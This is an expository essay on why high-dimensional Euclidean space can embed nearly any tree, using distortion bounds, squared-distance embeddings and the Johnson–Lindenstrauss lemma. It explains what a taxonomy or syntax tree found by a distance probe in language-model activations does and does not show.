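# Why high-dimensional spaces can fit any tree, and what a tree found in a neural network therefore shows

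## What does it mean to find a tree in a network's activations?

At each layer, a neural network that handles language computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every word or word fragment (a "token") in its input. Researchers call this vector an activation and its length the width, or d. The width was 1,024 in the larger version of BERT, a language model from 2018, and is several thousand in today's large language models. Each activation is a point in a space of d dimensions, so one can measure the distance between any two words and check whether the distances follow a known pattern.

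Grammarians break sentences into trees, and dictionaries of concepts arrange nouns into trees, where an owl is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal. Since 2019, researchers have reported that distances between activations in language models match both kinds of tree, often closely. How much a close match reveals about what the network learned depends on what the researchers measured, how they measured it, and what else could have produced the same result.

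### Trees and tree distance

A taxonomy is a tree of "is a kind of" relations. Much of this research uses WordNet, a hand-built database that links English word senses by such relations. WordNet is not quite a tree, since some senses sit under two parents, so researchers who want a clean one have to cut it out. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), for instance, samples 15-node trees from a contracted WordNet, with exactly two children under every node above the bottom row. A tree one row shorter has seven nodes:

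```
animal
├── bird
│   ├── owl
│   └── eagle
└── fish
    ├── shark
    └── salmon
```

The tree distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the path that joins them. Owl and bird are 1 apart. Owl and eagle are 2 apart, because the path goes up to bird and down again. Owl and shark are 4 apart. The tree's seven nodes make 21 pairs: six at distance 1, seven at distance 2, four at distance 3 and four at distance 4.

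The full list of distances determines which nodes are joined, since the pairs at distance 1 are the edges, but not which node is at the top. Making "owl" the root of the same tree would leave all 21 distances unchanged. So even a perfect match of distances doesn't show the direction of "is a kind of", and a researcher who wants the direction has to measure something else, such as each node's depth.

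### Distortion, and the looser scores

Suppose someone places the seven nodes as points in a space. Mathematicians measure how badly the placement misrepresents the tree by its distortion: the largest stretching of any distance times the largest shrinking of any distance. Write t(u,v) for the tree distance between nodes u and v, and f(u) for the point where u lands. Then

distortion = max [ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ / t(u,v) ] × max [ t(u,v) / ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ],

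where each maximum runs over all pairs of different nodes. Doubling the size of the whole picture doubles one factor and halves the other, so scale drops out. A distortion of 1 means a perfect copy up to scale.

For example, the tree can be drawn on paper in the shape of a letter H. Animal is at the centre (0, 0), with bird at (−1, 0) and fish at (1, 0). Owl is at (−1, 1), eagle at (−1, −1), shark at (1, 1) and salmon at (1, −1).

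| Pairs | How many | Tree distance | Distance on paper | Paper ÷ tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the six edges, e.g. bird–owl | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal to each bottom node | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| bird–fish, owl–eagle, shark–salmon | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| e.g. bird–shark | 4 | 3 | 2.24 | 0.75 |
| owl–shark, eagle–salmon | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| owl–salmon, eagle–shark | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.71 |

The largest stretch is 1 and the largest shrink is 2 (owl and shark, four edges apart, end up two units apart), so the distortion is 2. Whether that is bad depends on the purpose. Matoušek and Ziegler (2010), in their lecture notes in *Discrete and Computational Geometry*, write that a distortion of 1.2 is reasonable for drawing a picture and 2 already looks large, while designers of approximation algorithms are happy with a distortion that grows only logarithmically with the number of points.

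No placement in flat space gives this tree a distortion of exactly 1, however many dimensions the space has. *Embeddings of finite metric spaces in Hilbert space* (2013) explains why for a root with three leaves. The animal tree contains that shape because bird has three neighbours, animal, owl and eagle. Each neighbour must lie one unit from bird and two units from the other two neighbours. Two neighbours that far apart must be on opposite sides of bird, and three points cannot all be opposite one another.

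Papers on neural networks seldom report distortion. They report scores that forgive more.

The most common score is Spearman's rank correlation. The researcher ranks the pairs of points by tree distance and again by measured distance, then correlates the two rankings. The H drawing scores 0.90. Another score is the share of the tree's edges that appear in the "minimum spanning tree", which connects all the points using the least total length of line. The H drawing recovers all six edges. Mean average precision also concerns neighbours. The researcher starts at a node and moves outward, and each time a true neighbour turns up, notes what share of the points met so far are true neighbours. The score is the average of these shares across all nodes, and the H drawing gets a perfect 1.

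So the same drawing is perfect by two measures, very good by another, and off by a factor of two by distortion. These looser scores depend only on the order of the distances, so any change that keeps the order, such as squaring every distance, doesn't affect them. The gap between these scores and distortion can be much wider. *Low-distortion and GPU-compatible Tree Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) compares methods for placing a tree with three branches per node in hyperbolic space, a curved space with more room than flat space. With an older method, distances were off by 17% on average and mean average precision was 0.8, but the distortion was 169. Another method reduced the average error to 3% by placing groups of bottom nodes at a single point, which makes the distortion infinite.

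A looser score is enough for someone who only wants to know which concepts are neighbours, and they don't need to measure distortion. But "the distances match the tree" can mean any of these things, and a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

### The distance probe

An activation has to encode whatever information the network needs about a word, including its spelling, its grammatical role and the topic of the passage. There is no particular reason for the distance between two whole activations to depend mainly on the taxonomy. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, therefore looked for a linear map that keeps the relevant part of each activation and drops the rest. They reported that a single map recovered most of the grammatical tree in unseen English sentences.

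Their distance probe is a matrix B with k rows and d columns. It turns an activation x, with d numbers, into Bx, with k numbers. The probe's distance between two words with activations x and y is the squared straight-line distance after this step:

‖Bx − By‖² = (x − y)ᵀBᵀB(x − y).

The researcher trains B on pairs of words with known tree distances, gradually adjusting its entries to reduce the total gap between the tree distance and the probe's distance. The network does not change. The probe's rank, k, is the number of dimensions it keeps. Directions that B discards don't affect the probe's distance, so two different activations can be at distance zero. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because that worked better in practice. Squaring a distance does not change the spanning tree it yields.

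The method has hardly changed since. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits the same probe with k = 64 and scores it by the share of edges it recovers. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) had already extended the method from grammar to WordNet by training probes on the taxonomic distances between pairs of nouns and pairs of verbs.

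A toy case shows what B can do. Take a network of width 3 with these activations:

- bird: (0, 0, 6)
- owl: (1, 0, 1)
- eagle: (0, 1, 3)

The raw squared distances are 26 for bird–owl, 10 for bird–eagle and 6 for owl–eagle. In the tree, the corresponding distances are 1, 1 and 2. The mismatch comes from the third coordinate, which might track something like how common the word is. If B has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), it deletes that coordinate, and the squared distances then match the tree exactly.

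If B instead has the rows (−1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the squared distances are 1 for bird–owl, 1 for owl–eagle and 2 for bird–eagle. These distances also match a tree exactly, but the tree is now a chain in which an eagle is a kind of owl. The activations are the same in both cases, and only the tree that the researcher chose to fit has changed. Three points are easy to fit, but a real taxonomy has thousands of nodes, so how much a fit shows depends heavily on width and rank.

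### Raw, fixed and trained distances

A researcher who reports a tree in the activations may have done any of three things.

The simplest way to look for a tree is to measure the raw distances between activations, without adjusting anything to make them match the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Manning's paper, argues in a thought experiment that if the raw distances happened to equal the tree distances, that would be "rather convincing evidence" that the network had implicitly learned to embed the tree.

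The researcher may also apply a fixed transformation before measuring. Whitening is an example: it rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. The rule for whitening uses the activations but never the tree. It may make a tree easier or harder to see, but it cannot aim at one. (This holds only if the researcher settles on the rule in advance. Trying twenty rules and keeping the one with the best tree is a kind of training, done by hand.)

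A distance probe differs from both of these cases because its transformation is trained. Training adjusts the entries of B so that the probe's distances match the tree distances between the training words as closely as possible. With k = 64 and BERT's width of 1,024, B has 65,536 entries to adjust, while the seven-node tree has 21 distances to match.

*Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) concludes that text and speech models build linear subspaces during training whose distances represent linguistic structure, including the WordNet noun taxonomy. For nouns held out of the probe's training, the best correlation with WordNet distances was about 0.41, so the probe recovered the taxonomy only partially.

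Orhan and colleagues plot one language model's activations before and after applying a trained probe. Before the probe, the nouns fall only roughly into large categories, with many small clusters in no clear order. Afterwards, the clusters follow the WordNet hierarchy. The researchers take this to mean that the taxonomy occupies a subspace of the activations, which the probe locates. This reading is reasonable, but the plots would also change in this way if the probe had supplied some of the order.

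### What a good fit is evidence for

Hewitt and Manning acknowledge in their blog post that no probe can establish whether a model learned something, only whether the model encodes it in a form that the probe can extract. A good fit is therefore evidence that a network learned the hierarchy only to the extent that the fit would have been worse if it had not.

Bayes' rule makes "as far as" precise. Let H be the hypothesis that the network learned the hierarchy, and E the observation that the fit reached some high score. Then

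odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares the chance of a good fit if the network learned the hierarchy with the chance of a good fit if it did not.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher starts out 50% confident that a network has learned the hierarchy, and that a network that had learned it would give a good fit 95% of the time. If a network that had not learned it would give a good fit 5% of the time, the ratio is 19 and the researcher should move to 95%. If the probe is so flexible that a network that had not learned the hierarchy would give a good fit 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.06 and the researcher should move only to about 51%. The experiment and its score could look identical in both cases. In the toy example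 with the owl and the eagle, both chances are 1, so the perfect fit provides no evidence that the network learned the hierarchy.

A higher score is therefore not necessarily better evidence. A researcher can usually raise the score by allowing the probe a higher rank, but a higher rank also makes a good fit more likely for a network that learned nothing about the taxonomy.

The harder problem is that "not H" covers many different networks. The activations might be unrelated to the meanings of the words, or they might reflect something real that only resembles the taxonomy. For example, Orhan and colleagues point out that a speech model could put "dog" and "hunting dog", which should be close together in WordNet, near each other because they share a sound.

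Suppose that these two alternatives are equally likely if H is false, and that a good fit would occur 2% of the time under the unrelated activations but 60% of the time under the lookalike. The overall chance of a good fit without H is then 31%, the ratio is about 3, and the undecided researcher should become 75% confident in H. A researcher who compared the network only with random vectors would use the 2%, get a ratio of 47.5, and become 98% confident.

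## How faithfully can flat space copy the distances in a tree?

Geometry partly affects how often a good fit would turn up in a network that never learned the hierarchy. Finding a taxonomy in flat space is a much less striking coincidence if every tree fits there than if only a few unusual trees do. Flat, or Euclidean, space is the ordinary kind, where Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance between two points, and it is where researchers measure distances between activations. Suppose for now that it has as many dimensions as needed.

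### Only chains have exact copies

The bird node in the animal tree, with its three neighbours, already rules out an exact copy. A short calculation shows how far off the best placement must be. Put a node at the origin and its k neighbours at v₁, …, vₖ. Multiplying out the squares gives

Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² = k Σ ‖vᵢ‖² − ‖Σ vᵢ‖²,

where the sum on the left runs over all pairs of neighbours. If every neighbour lies within distance 1 of the centre, the right-hand side is at most k². There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance between two neighbours is at most 2k/(k − 1).

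With three neighbours, the average squared distance between them is at most 3. An exact copy would need 4, because any two neighbours are two edges apart. So at least one pair is no more than √3 ≈ 1.73 apart when it should be 2 apart, and the distortion is at least 2/√3 ≈ 1.15. Linial notes in *Finite Metric Spaces* that the best placement is flat on a plane, with the three edges at 120° to one another. Its distortion is exactly 2/√3.

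Any tree that is not a simple chain has a node with at least three neighbours. That node and any three of its neighbours rule out an exact copy in flat space, wherever they sit in the tree. Only chains, which fit along a straight line, can be copied exactly.

Adding more neighbours makes little difference. For a star, which is a centre joined to k leaves, the same calculation gives a distortion of at least √(2(k − 1)/k). Placing the leaves at the corners of a regular simplex (the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle) achieves this minimum, which stays below √2 ≈ 1.41 however many leaves there are. A larger distortion has to come from branching that repeats level after level.

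### How fast the distortion grows

The standard test case is the complete binary tree of depth h, in which every node above the bottom row has two children and the bottom row is h edges below the root. Jean Bourgain proved in 1986 that the smallest possible distortion for this tree is of order √(log h), meaning it stays between two fixed multiples of √(log h) as h grows. *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2003) proves the lower bound in three pages of elementary algebra.

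A complete binary tree of depth h has n = 2ʰ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, so log h is roughly log log n. Jiří Matoušek showed in 1999 that every tree with n nodes has a placement with distortion of order √(log log n) or less. Up to a constant factor, then, no tree needs more distortion than a complete binary tree of similar size. *Trees and Markov convexity* (Lee, Naor and Peres, 2007) proves the stronger result that an infinite tree fits into flat space with finite distortion unless it contains copies of arbitrarily large complete binary trees.

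The function √(log log n) grows very slowly. Using natural logarithms, it is 1.56 for a tree of 100,000 nodes and 2.28 for one of 10⁸⁰ nodes. For general networks of points and edges, the worst case is of order log n, which goes from 11.5 to 184 over the same range, so trees are among the easier networks to copy into flat space.

The slow rate also holds for some structures that are only tree-like. In *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics*, Popescu (2026) studied hypergraphs, in which one "edge" can join any number of points, and measured the distance between two edges by the number of overlapping edges needed to get from one to the other. For hypergraphs whose edges fit together in a tree-like way (α-acyclic hypergraphs), the worst distortion is of order √(log log n). Without that restriction, it is of order log n.

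### Where the lower bound comes from

*Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (Kloeckner, 2013) gives perhaps the easiest argument, based on the idea that a good copy of a deep binary tree always contains a better copy of a tree half as deep.

If we scale the placement so that no distance shrinks, no edge is longer than D, the distortion. We can also shift it to put a node at the origin, with its parent at u and its two children at v and w. All three points lie within D of the origin, and v and w are at least 2 apart. For v to be 2D from u, it would have to lie directly opposite u, and so would w. But v and w would then be the same point, so at least one of them must be less than 2D from u.

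Pythagorean arithmetic says how much closer. Since v and w are at least 2 apart, their midpoint lies within √(D² − 1) of the origin, and so

‖u − v‖² + ‖u − w‖² ≤ 4D² + 4D√(D² − 1) ≤ 8D² − 2.

The closer grandchild is therefore at a squared distance of at most 4D² − 1 from u.

Now we start at the root and keep only the closer grandchild below each child, which leaves two grandchildren per node. We repeat this from each grandchild we kept, down to the bottom of the tree. The surviving nodes form a complete binary tree of half the depth, in which each new edge spans two old ones. We then halve all the distances in flat space to restore the scale. They are still at least as long as the corresponding distances in the new tree, and every edge now has length at most √(D² − ¼).

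So each halving of the depth lowers D² by at least ¼. A tree of depth 2ᵏ allows k halvings before it reaches depth 1, where D is still at least 1. Working backwards,

D ≥ √(1 + k/4) = √(1 + ¼ log₂ h).

This is the √(log h) growth. Kloeckner's proof applies to flat space and many other spaces. Its leading term for flat space is √(log₂ h)/(2√2), and the Pythagorean version improves the constant from 1/(2√2) to ½.

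Linial and Saks reach the same rate by averaging. They follow a path from the root to a leaf and measure the bend in stretches of 2, 4, 8 or more edges. The bend is the distance from the middle of a stretch to the midpoint of its two ends, divided by the length of the stretch. An inequality derived from the parallelogram law limits the sum of the squared bends to the sum of the squared edge lengths, which is of order n for a path with n edges. The path has about n log n such stretches, so the average squared bend is of order 1/log n, and most stretches of a long path are nearly straight. But if two branches both continue the same stem in a nearly straight line, their tips are close together, although the tree puts them far apart. *Finite Metric Spaces* cites this proof alongside Bourgain's, and *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) surveys several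 others.

### A placement that works at depth 18

Bourgain also gave a placement that comes close to the limit. Baudier (2014), in *On the (β)-distortion of some infinite graphs*, writes it out for any tree whose edges all have length 1. Give every edge of the tree its own axis, at right angles to all the others. To place a node of depth m, follow the path from the root down to it, through edges 1 to m, and set

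f(x) = √m e₁ + √(m−1) e₂ + … + √1 eₘ,

where eᵢ is the unit vector along the axis of the i-th edge on the path. The coefficient of the i-th axis is √(m − i + 1), and the root goes to the origin.

In the animal tree, bird has a coefficient of 1 on the axis for the edge animal–bird. Owl has a coefficient of √2 on that axis and 1 on the axis for bird–owl. An edge's coefficient grows as the path continues past it. If every coefficient were 1, two nodes 36 edges apart would be only √36 = 6 units apart, because the steps are perpendicular. Neighbours would be 1 unit apart, so the distortion would be at least 6. Larger coefficients near the root move distant branches further apart.

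They also lengthen the edges, though only a little. Compare a node of depth m with its parent. The new axis contributes 1 to the squared distance, and each older axis contributes (√(j+1) − √j)² for some j between 1 and m − 1. Since √(j+1) − √j equals 1/(√(j+1) + √j), its square is less than 1/(4j). Adding these up gives

‖f(child) − f(parent)‖² ≤ 1 + ¼(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m−1)) = 1 + ¼H,

where H is the harmonic number of m − 1. The harmonic numbers grow like a logarithm, which is why the logarithm of the depth appears in the bound. Any longer path is a series of edges, so no distance in the tree stretches by more than the largest edge does.

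For the shrinking, take two nodes that lie a and b edges below their last common ancestor. Their paths share no edges below that point. The axes on the two separate branches alone contribute

(1 + 2 + … + a) + (1 + 2 + … + b) ≥ (a² + b²)/2 ≥ (a + b)²/4

to the squared distance. The distance is then at least (a + b)/2, half the tree distance.

At depth 18 the harmonic number of 17 is 3.44, so the largest stretch is at most √(1 + 0.86) ≈ 1.36. No distance shrinks by more than a factor of 2, so the distortion is at most 2.73. For a complete tree of this depth, adding up the exact terms gives 2.55. The bound doesn't depend on the number of nodes, so it is the same for a binary tree of depth 18, which has 524,287 nodes, and a tree of the same depth with ten children per node, which has more than 10¹⁸.

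Here is how the placement compares with the limit from the halving argument:

| Depth | Smallest distortion the halving argument allows for a complete binary tree | Largest distortion of Bourgain's placement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 | 2.42 |
| 18 | 1.41 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 3.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.40 | 4.29 |

The depth formula can be too loose for long trees with few branches. Flat space can copy a chain of a million nodes exactly, but the formula allows a distortion of about 4. Baudier and Zhang (2015), in *(β)-distortion of some infinite graphs*, explain how Matoušek solved this problem. He gives one axis to each of a set of downward paths rather than to each edge, and chooses the paths so that any route from the root to a leaf passes through only a few of them. This is possible in any tree if, at every fork, the current path continues into the largest branch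 and new paths start in the others. A route that leaves its path then enters a branch with less than half the remaining nodes, which can happen at most log₂ n times in a tree of n nodes. The bound now depends on the number of paths on a route instead of the depth, so √(log h) becomes √(log log n).

Suppose a researcher reports that distances between activations copy an 18-level taxonomy with a distortion of 2.7. Flat space has room for an equally good copy of any other tree of that depth, including the same taxonomy with its labels shuffled. The theorem guarantees only that such an arrangement exists, so raw activations from a network that ignored the taxonomy might not come close to it. The risk of fitting a taxonomy the network ignored is greater with a trained probe, because training searches for such an arrangement.

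### Squared distances remove the obstacle

But the distance probe uses squared distance, and Hewitt and Manning asked why that worked better. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) offered a mathematical answer: any tree can be laid out in flat space so that the squared distance between two points equals their distance in the tree.

The construction is simpler than Bourgain's. The root is at the origin, and every other node is one unit from its parent, along an axis that no other edge uses. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so this takes n − 1 dimensions.

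If two nodes are t edges apart, the path between them has t steps of length 1, each perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared straight-line distance between the nodes is 1 + 1 + … + 1 = t. The squared distance therefore equals the tree distance for every pair.

For the seven-node tree the coordinates are all zeros and ones:

| Node | bird axis | fish axis | owl axis | eagle axis | shark axis | salmon axis |
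|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| owl | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eagle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| shark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| salmon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squared distance between two rows is the number of columns in which they differ. Owl and eagle differ in two columns, bird and shark in three, owl and shark in four. Each row is simply a list of the categories that the node belongs to. (Adding up the differences without squaring gives the same numbers, because every difference is 0 or 1. This is why, as Linial notes, every tree has an exact copy under "city-block" distance, the sum of the differences along each axis.)

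Two neighbours of bird must now be √2 apart, which puts them at right angles instead of in opposite directions. This solves the problem with three neighbours, because with enough dimensions, any number of directions can be at right angles to one another.

All exact squared-distance copies of a given tree have the same shape, though they may be rotated or shifted. The distances make every two edges perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues call this arrangement the canonical Pythagorean embedding of the tree.

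Measured by ordinary distance, the six-dimensional copy of the animal tree has a distortion of 2, the same as the H drawing. But its distances are in the same order as the tree's, so its rank correlation with the tree is 1, compared with 0.90 for the H drawing. Every tree has a squared-distance copy, and squaring doesn't change the order of distances, so every tree can reach a rank correlation of 1 in flat space even when a researcher uses ordinary distances.

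Coenen and colleagues also checked how close BERT comes to the ideal arrangement, in which every edge has squared length 1. They applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to parsed sentences and averaged the squared edge lengths for each grammatical relation. The averages ranged from around 1.2 to 2.5, and the researchers suggest that BERT's version of syntax has a quantitative side that ordinary grammar trees lack. Flat space allows an exact copy of each sentence's tree, so geometry can't be the reason for the uneven lengths. The unevenness could come from the activations, as the researchers suggest, or from using one matrix B for every sentence.

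### Why the square and not some other power

Squaring is one of many ways to rescale a distance. Say that a placement has power p if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ᵖ = t(u,v)

for every pair of nodes. Power 1 is an exact copy in the ordinary sense and power 2 is a squared-distance copy. Might a smaller power, such as 1.9, also work for every tree?

No power p below 2 works for every tree, because a large enough star always breaks the condition. In a star with k leaves, each leaf would have to be at distance 1 from the centre, and any two leaves at a squared distance of 2²ᐟᵖ from each other, which is more than 2 when p is less than 2. But the calculation for the neighbours of a node limits the average squared distance between leaves to 2k/(k − 1), which falls towards 2 as k grows. At power 1.9, the squared distance would have to be 2.0743. The limit is 2.0769 for 27 leaves and 2.0741 for 28, so 27 leaves fit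 but 28 don't.

Sánchez (2011), in *On the supremal p-negative type of a finite metric space*, derives the exact threshold for stars. In terms of powers, the smallest that works for a star with k leaves is 2/log₂(2k/(k − 1)), which is 1.26 for three leaves, 1.74 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred. Sánchez also cites a result by other mathematicians, which implies that every finite tree has an exact copy at some power below 2. That power depends on the tree, and no single power below 2 works for every tree.

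Larger powers cause no difficulty. Isaac Schoenberg proved in the 1930s that if a set of distances has an exact copy at one power, it also has one at every larger power. Robertson (2023), in *Negative type and bi-lipschitz embeddings into Hilbert space*, gives a modern statement of the theorem. For trees there is a direct way to see why it holds:

1. Pick a number r between 0 and 1. Put the root at a unit vector, and place each child at r times its parent's vector plus √(1 − r²) times a new perpendicular unit vector.
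2. All the nodes are then unit vectors, and the inner product of two nodes t edges apart is rᵗ. Their squared distance is 2(1 − rᵗ), which rises quickly at first and then levels off.
3. Make many such placements with different values of r, give each a weight, and join their coordinates into one long vector. The squared distances add up. With the right weights, the total is proportional to tᵃ for any chosen a between 0 and 1.

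A copy whose squared distances are tᵃ is a copy at power 2/a, and 2/a can be any number above 2. The right weights involve an integral over all values of r, but the n nodes of a finite tree still span at most n − 1 dimensions. Coenen and colleagues remark that nobody seems to have as simple a picture of these copies as of the copy at power 2.

So 2 is the smallest power of straight-line distance that can copy every tree exactly. That makes squared distance a natural choice for a probe, for reasons unrelated to language or BERT. Given enough dimensions, geometry doesn't rule out any tree for a probe scored on squared distance, whether it's a real taxonomy or a scrambled one in which an eagle is a kind of owl. The copy is still close if the steps are only nearly perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are. The number of dimensions can still be a limit, because the exact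 copy uses one for every edge, and a large taxonomy has far more edges than an activation has coordinates.

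## How many dimensions does a tree need?

Placing the 100,000 nodes of a taxonomy so that the squared distances between points exactly equal the distances in the tree takes 99,999 dimensions. Researchers don't expect activations to match a taxonomy exactly, though. If they accept errors of 10 or 20% in the squared distances, the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and a few thousand can be enough for a tree of this size.

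### Low dimensions run out of room

The simplest obstacle is crowding. Take a star with n leaves and place it in d dimensions, scaled so that no distance shrinks. Any two leaves are then at least 2 apart, and every leaf is within D of the centre, where D is the distortion. Now draw a ball of radius 1 around each leaf. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius D + 1 around the centre. The volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so

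n ≤ (D + 1)ᵈ, and therefore D ≥ n^(1/d) − 1.

For a thousand leaves, this bound is about 31 in the plane, 9 in three dimensions and 3 in five. It stops mattering at eight dimensions, where it falls below the distortion of 1.41 that a large star needs in any flat space. In ten dimensions it is just under 1, so it rules out nothing, since every placement has a distortion of at least 1.

Other trees behave similarly. *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces* (Gupta, 2000) showed that a tree with L leaves can be placed in d dimensions with distortion of order L^(1/(d−1)), up to logarithmic factors. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) improved this in the plane by showing that every tree with n nodes and edges of length 1 can be placed with distortion of order √n. The star shows that no better rate is possible for all trees. The same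 paper used "fans" of long paths that meet at a single node to show that Gupta's dependence on the number of leaves is the best possible in general.

So a tree that is well arranged in the original space may look badly distorted in a two-dimensional plot, because the plane doesn't have enough room for it.

Crowding also limits squared-distance copies, but only mildly. If every squared distance may be off by up to 10%, the leaves of a star lie within √1.1 of the centre and at least √1.8 from each other. By the same comparison of volumes, a thousand leaves need at least 8 dimensions and a million need at least 15. The real requirement is higher, but this minimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of leaves.

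### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has far more that are almost perpendicular. Picking directions at random is enough to find these.

To see why, we can take two random directions and rotate the space so that the first one points along the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then the first coordinate of the second vector. That vector has length 1, so the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. All the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√d.

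In the plane, the cosine of the angle between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the angle could be almost anything. In 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical pair is within one degree of a right angle.

The cosine is very rarely large. The chance that it exceeds t in size is at most 2e^(−dt²/2). Adding up this chance over all pairs shows that 4,096 dimensions hold at least 28,000 directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below 0.1 in size. With a limit of 0.2, the number is about 6 × 10¹⁷. Gupta's lecture notes *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma* show that, in general, the number of directions grows exponentially in t²d.

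### One random vector per edge

This suggests a simple way to place a tree, which Coenen and colleagues call a random branch embedding. The root goes at the origin. Every edge gets its own random vector in d dimensions, with each coordinate drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Every other node goes at its parent's position plus the vector for the edge between them.

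Consider two nodes m edges apart. The difference between their positions is a sum of m independent vectors, some with a minus sign, which makes no difference to the distribution. Each coordinate of the sum is normal with variance m/d. The squared distance adds up the squares of d such coordinates, so

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = (m/d) · χ²,

where χ² is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. That sum has mean d and variance 2d. The squared distance therefore has mean m, which is the tree distance, and standard deviation (m/d)√(2d) = m√(2/d).

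(Coenen and colleagues print the standard deviation as √(m/2k). This is a slip. Their theorem never defines k, and their own proof gives the difference between the two positions the distribution used here, which leads to m√(2/d).)

In d dimensions, the relative error is √(2/d) for any tree distance and any tree shape. It is 2.2% at d = 4,096 and 18% at d = 64, a rank that researchers have used for probes.

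If every edge vector has length exactly 1 and a random direction, the distance between adjacent nodes is exactly right. The squared distance between two nodes m edges apart is m plus twice a sum of m(m − 1)/2 cosines, each with a plus or minus sign. The cosines are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/d, so the squared distance has standard deviation √(2m(m − 1)/d). For long paths this is nearly the same as before, so almost all the error on a long path comes from edges that aren't quite perpendicular.

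A 1,000-node tree has 499,500 pairs of nodes, so some will have unusually large errors by chance. At d = 4,096, the worst pair should be off by roughly 11%, about five times the typical error. Fewer than 5% of random draws have any pair off by more than 12%.

### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

The random branch embedding is a special case of a much more general result. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in the 1980s that any n points in flat space, however many dimensions they occupy, have a copy in order log n/ε² dimensions in which every squared distance is within a factor 1 ± ε of the original. Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give a version with an explicit constant. It is enough to have

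d ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

Their proof uses a random projection, and it is short:

1. Choose a random d-dimensional subspace, project all the points onto it, and scale the result up so that the average squared length is right.
2. For any one pair of points, the projection shrinks or stretches the squared distance by a random factor that concentrates near 1. If d satisfies the inequality, the chance that the factor falls outside 1 ± ε is at most 2/n².
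3. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one fails is at most n(n − 1)/2 × 2/n² = 1 − 1/n.
4. So the projection works for every pair at once with probability at least 1/n. That may be a small chance, but it isn't zero, so a projection that works must exist. In practice one can keep drawing until one turns up.

The exact squared-distance copy of a tree gives each edge its own axis. By the lemma, any such copy with n nodes can be mapped into on the order of log n/ε² dimensions, with every squared distance staying within a factor of 1 ± ε of the tree distance.

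Gupta's notes describe another version of the projection, which multiplies each point by a matrix of independent normal entries. This matrix turns each edge's axis in the exact copy into an independent random vector. The result is the random branch embedding, so its error formula also describes how well a random projection preserves a tree.

Here are the numbers for trees of different sizes. The last column gives the level of relative error that an average of one pair of nodes exceeds in a random branch embedding. This level depends only on the number of nodes, because the relative error has the same distribution for every pair in every tree.

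| Nodes | Dimensions for an exact copy | Enough for ±20%, by the lemma | Enough for ±10%, by the lemma | Error that one pair on average exceeds at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 1,600 | 5,900 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | 2,100 | 7,900 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 99,999 | 2,700 | 9,900 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 3,200 | 11,800 | 16% |

The first row shows that the lemma doesn't help with a thousand nodes, because it gives a larger number of dimensions than an exact copy needs. It starts to save dimensions at about 1,700 nodes for an error of 20% and about 7,700 nodes for 10%. A network of width 4,096 has room for an exact copy of any tree with up to 4,097 nodes, and most of the taxonomies that researchers have tested are smaller than that.

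The lemma matters for the larger trees. At width 4,096, going from a thousand nodes to a million raises the worst error only from about 11% to 16%. The lemma's bound is somewhat cautious. For a thousand nodes and a worst error of 10%, the bound is 5,900 dimensions, but counting the failures directly from the χ² distribution lowers it to about 4,700.

Random projection works for ordinary distance too. Bourgain's placement of a complete binary tree of depth 18 has a distortion of 2.55 but uses 524,286 dimensions. By the lemma, about 3,000 dimensions, which a network of ordinary width can provide, preserve its squared distances to within 20%. Ordinary distances then change by factors between √0.8 and √1.2, so the distortion rises by at most a factor of √(1.2/0.8) ≈ 1.22, to about 3.1.

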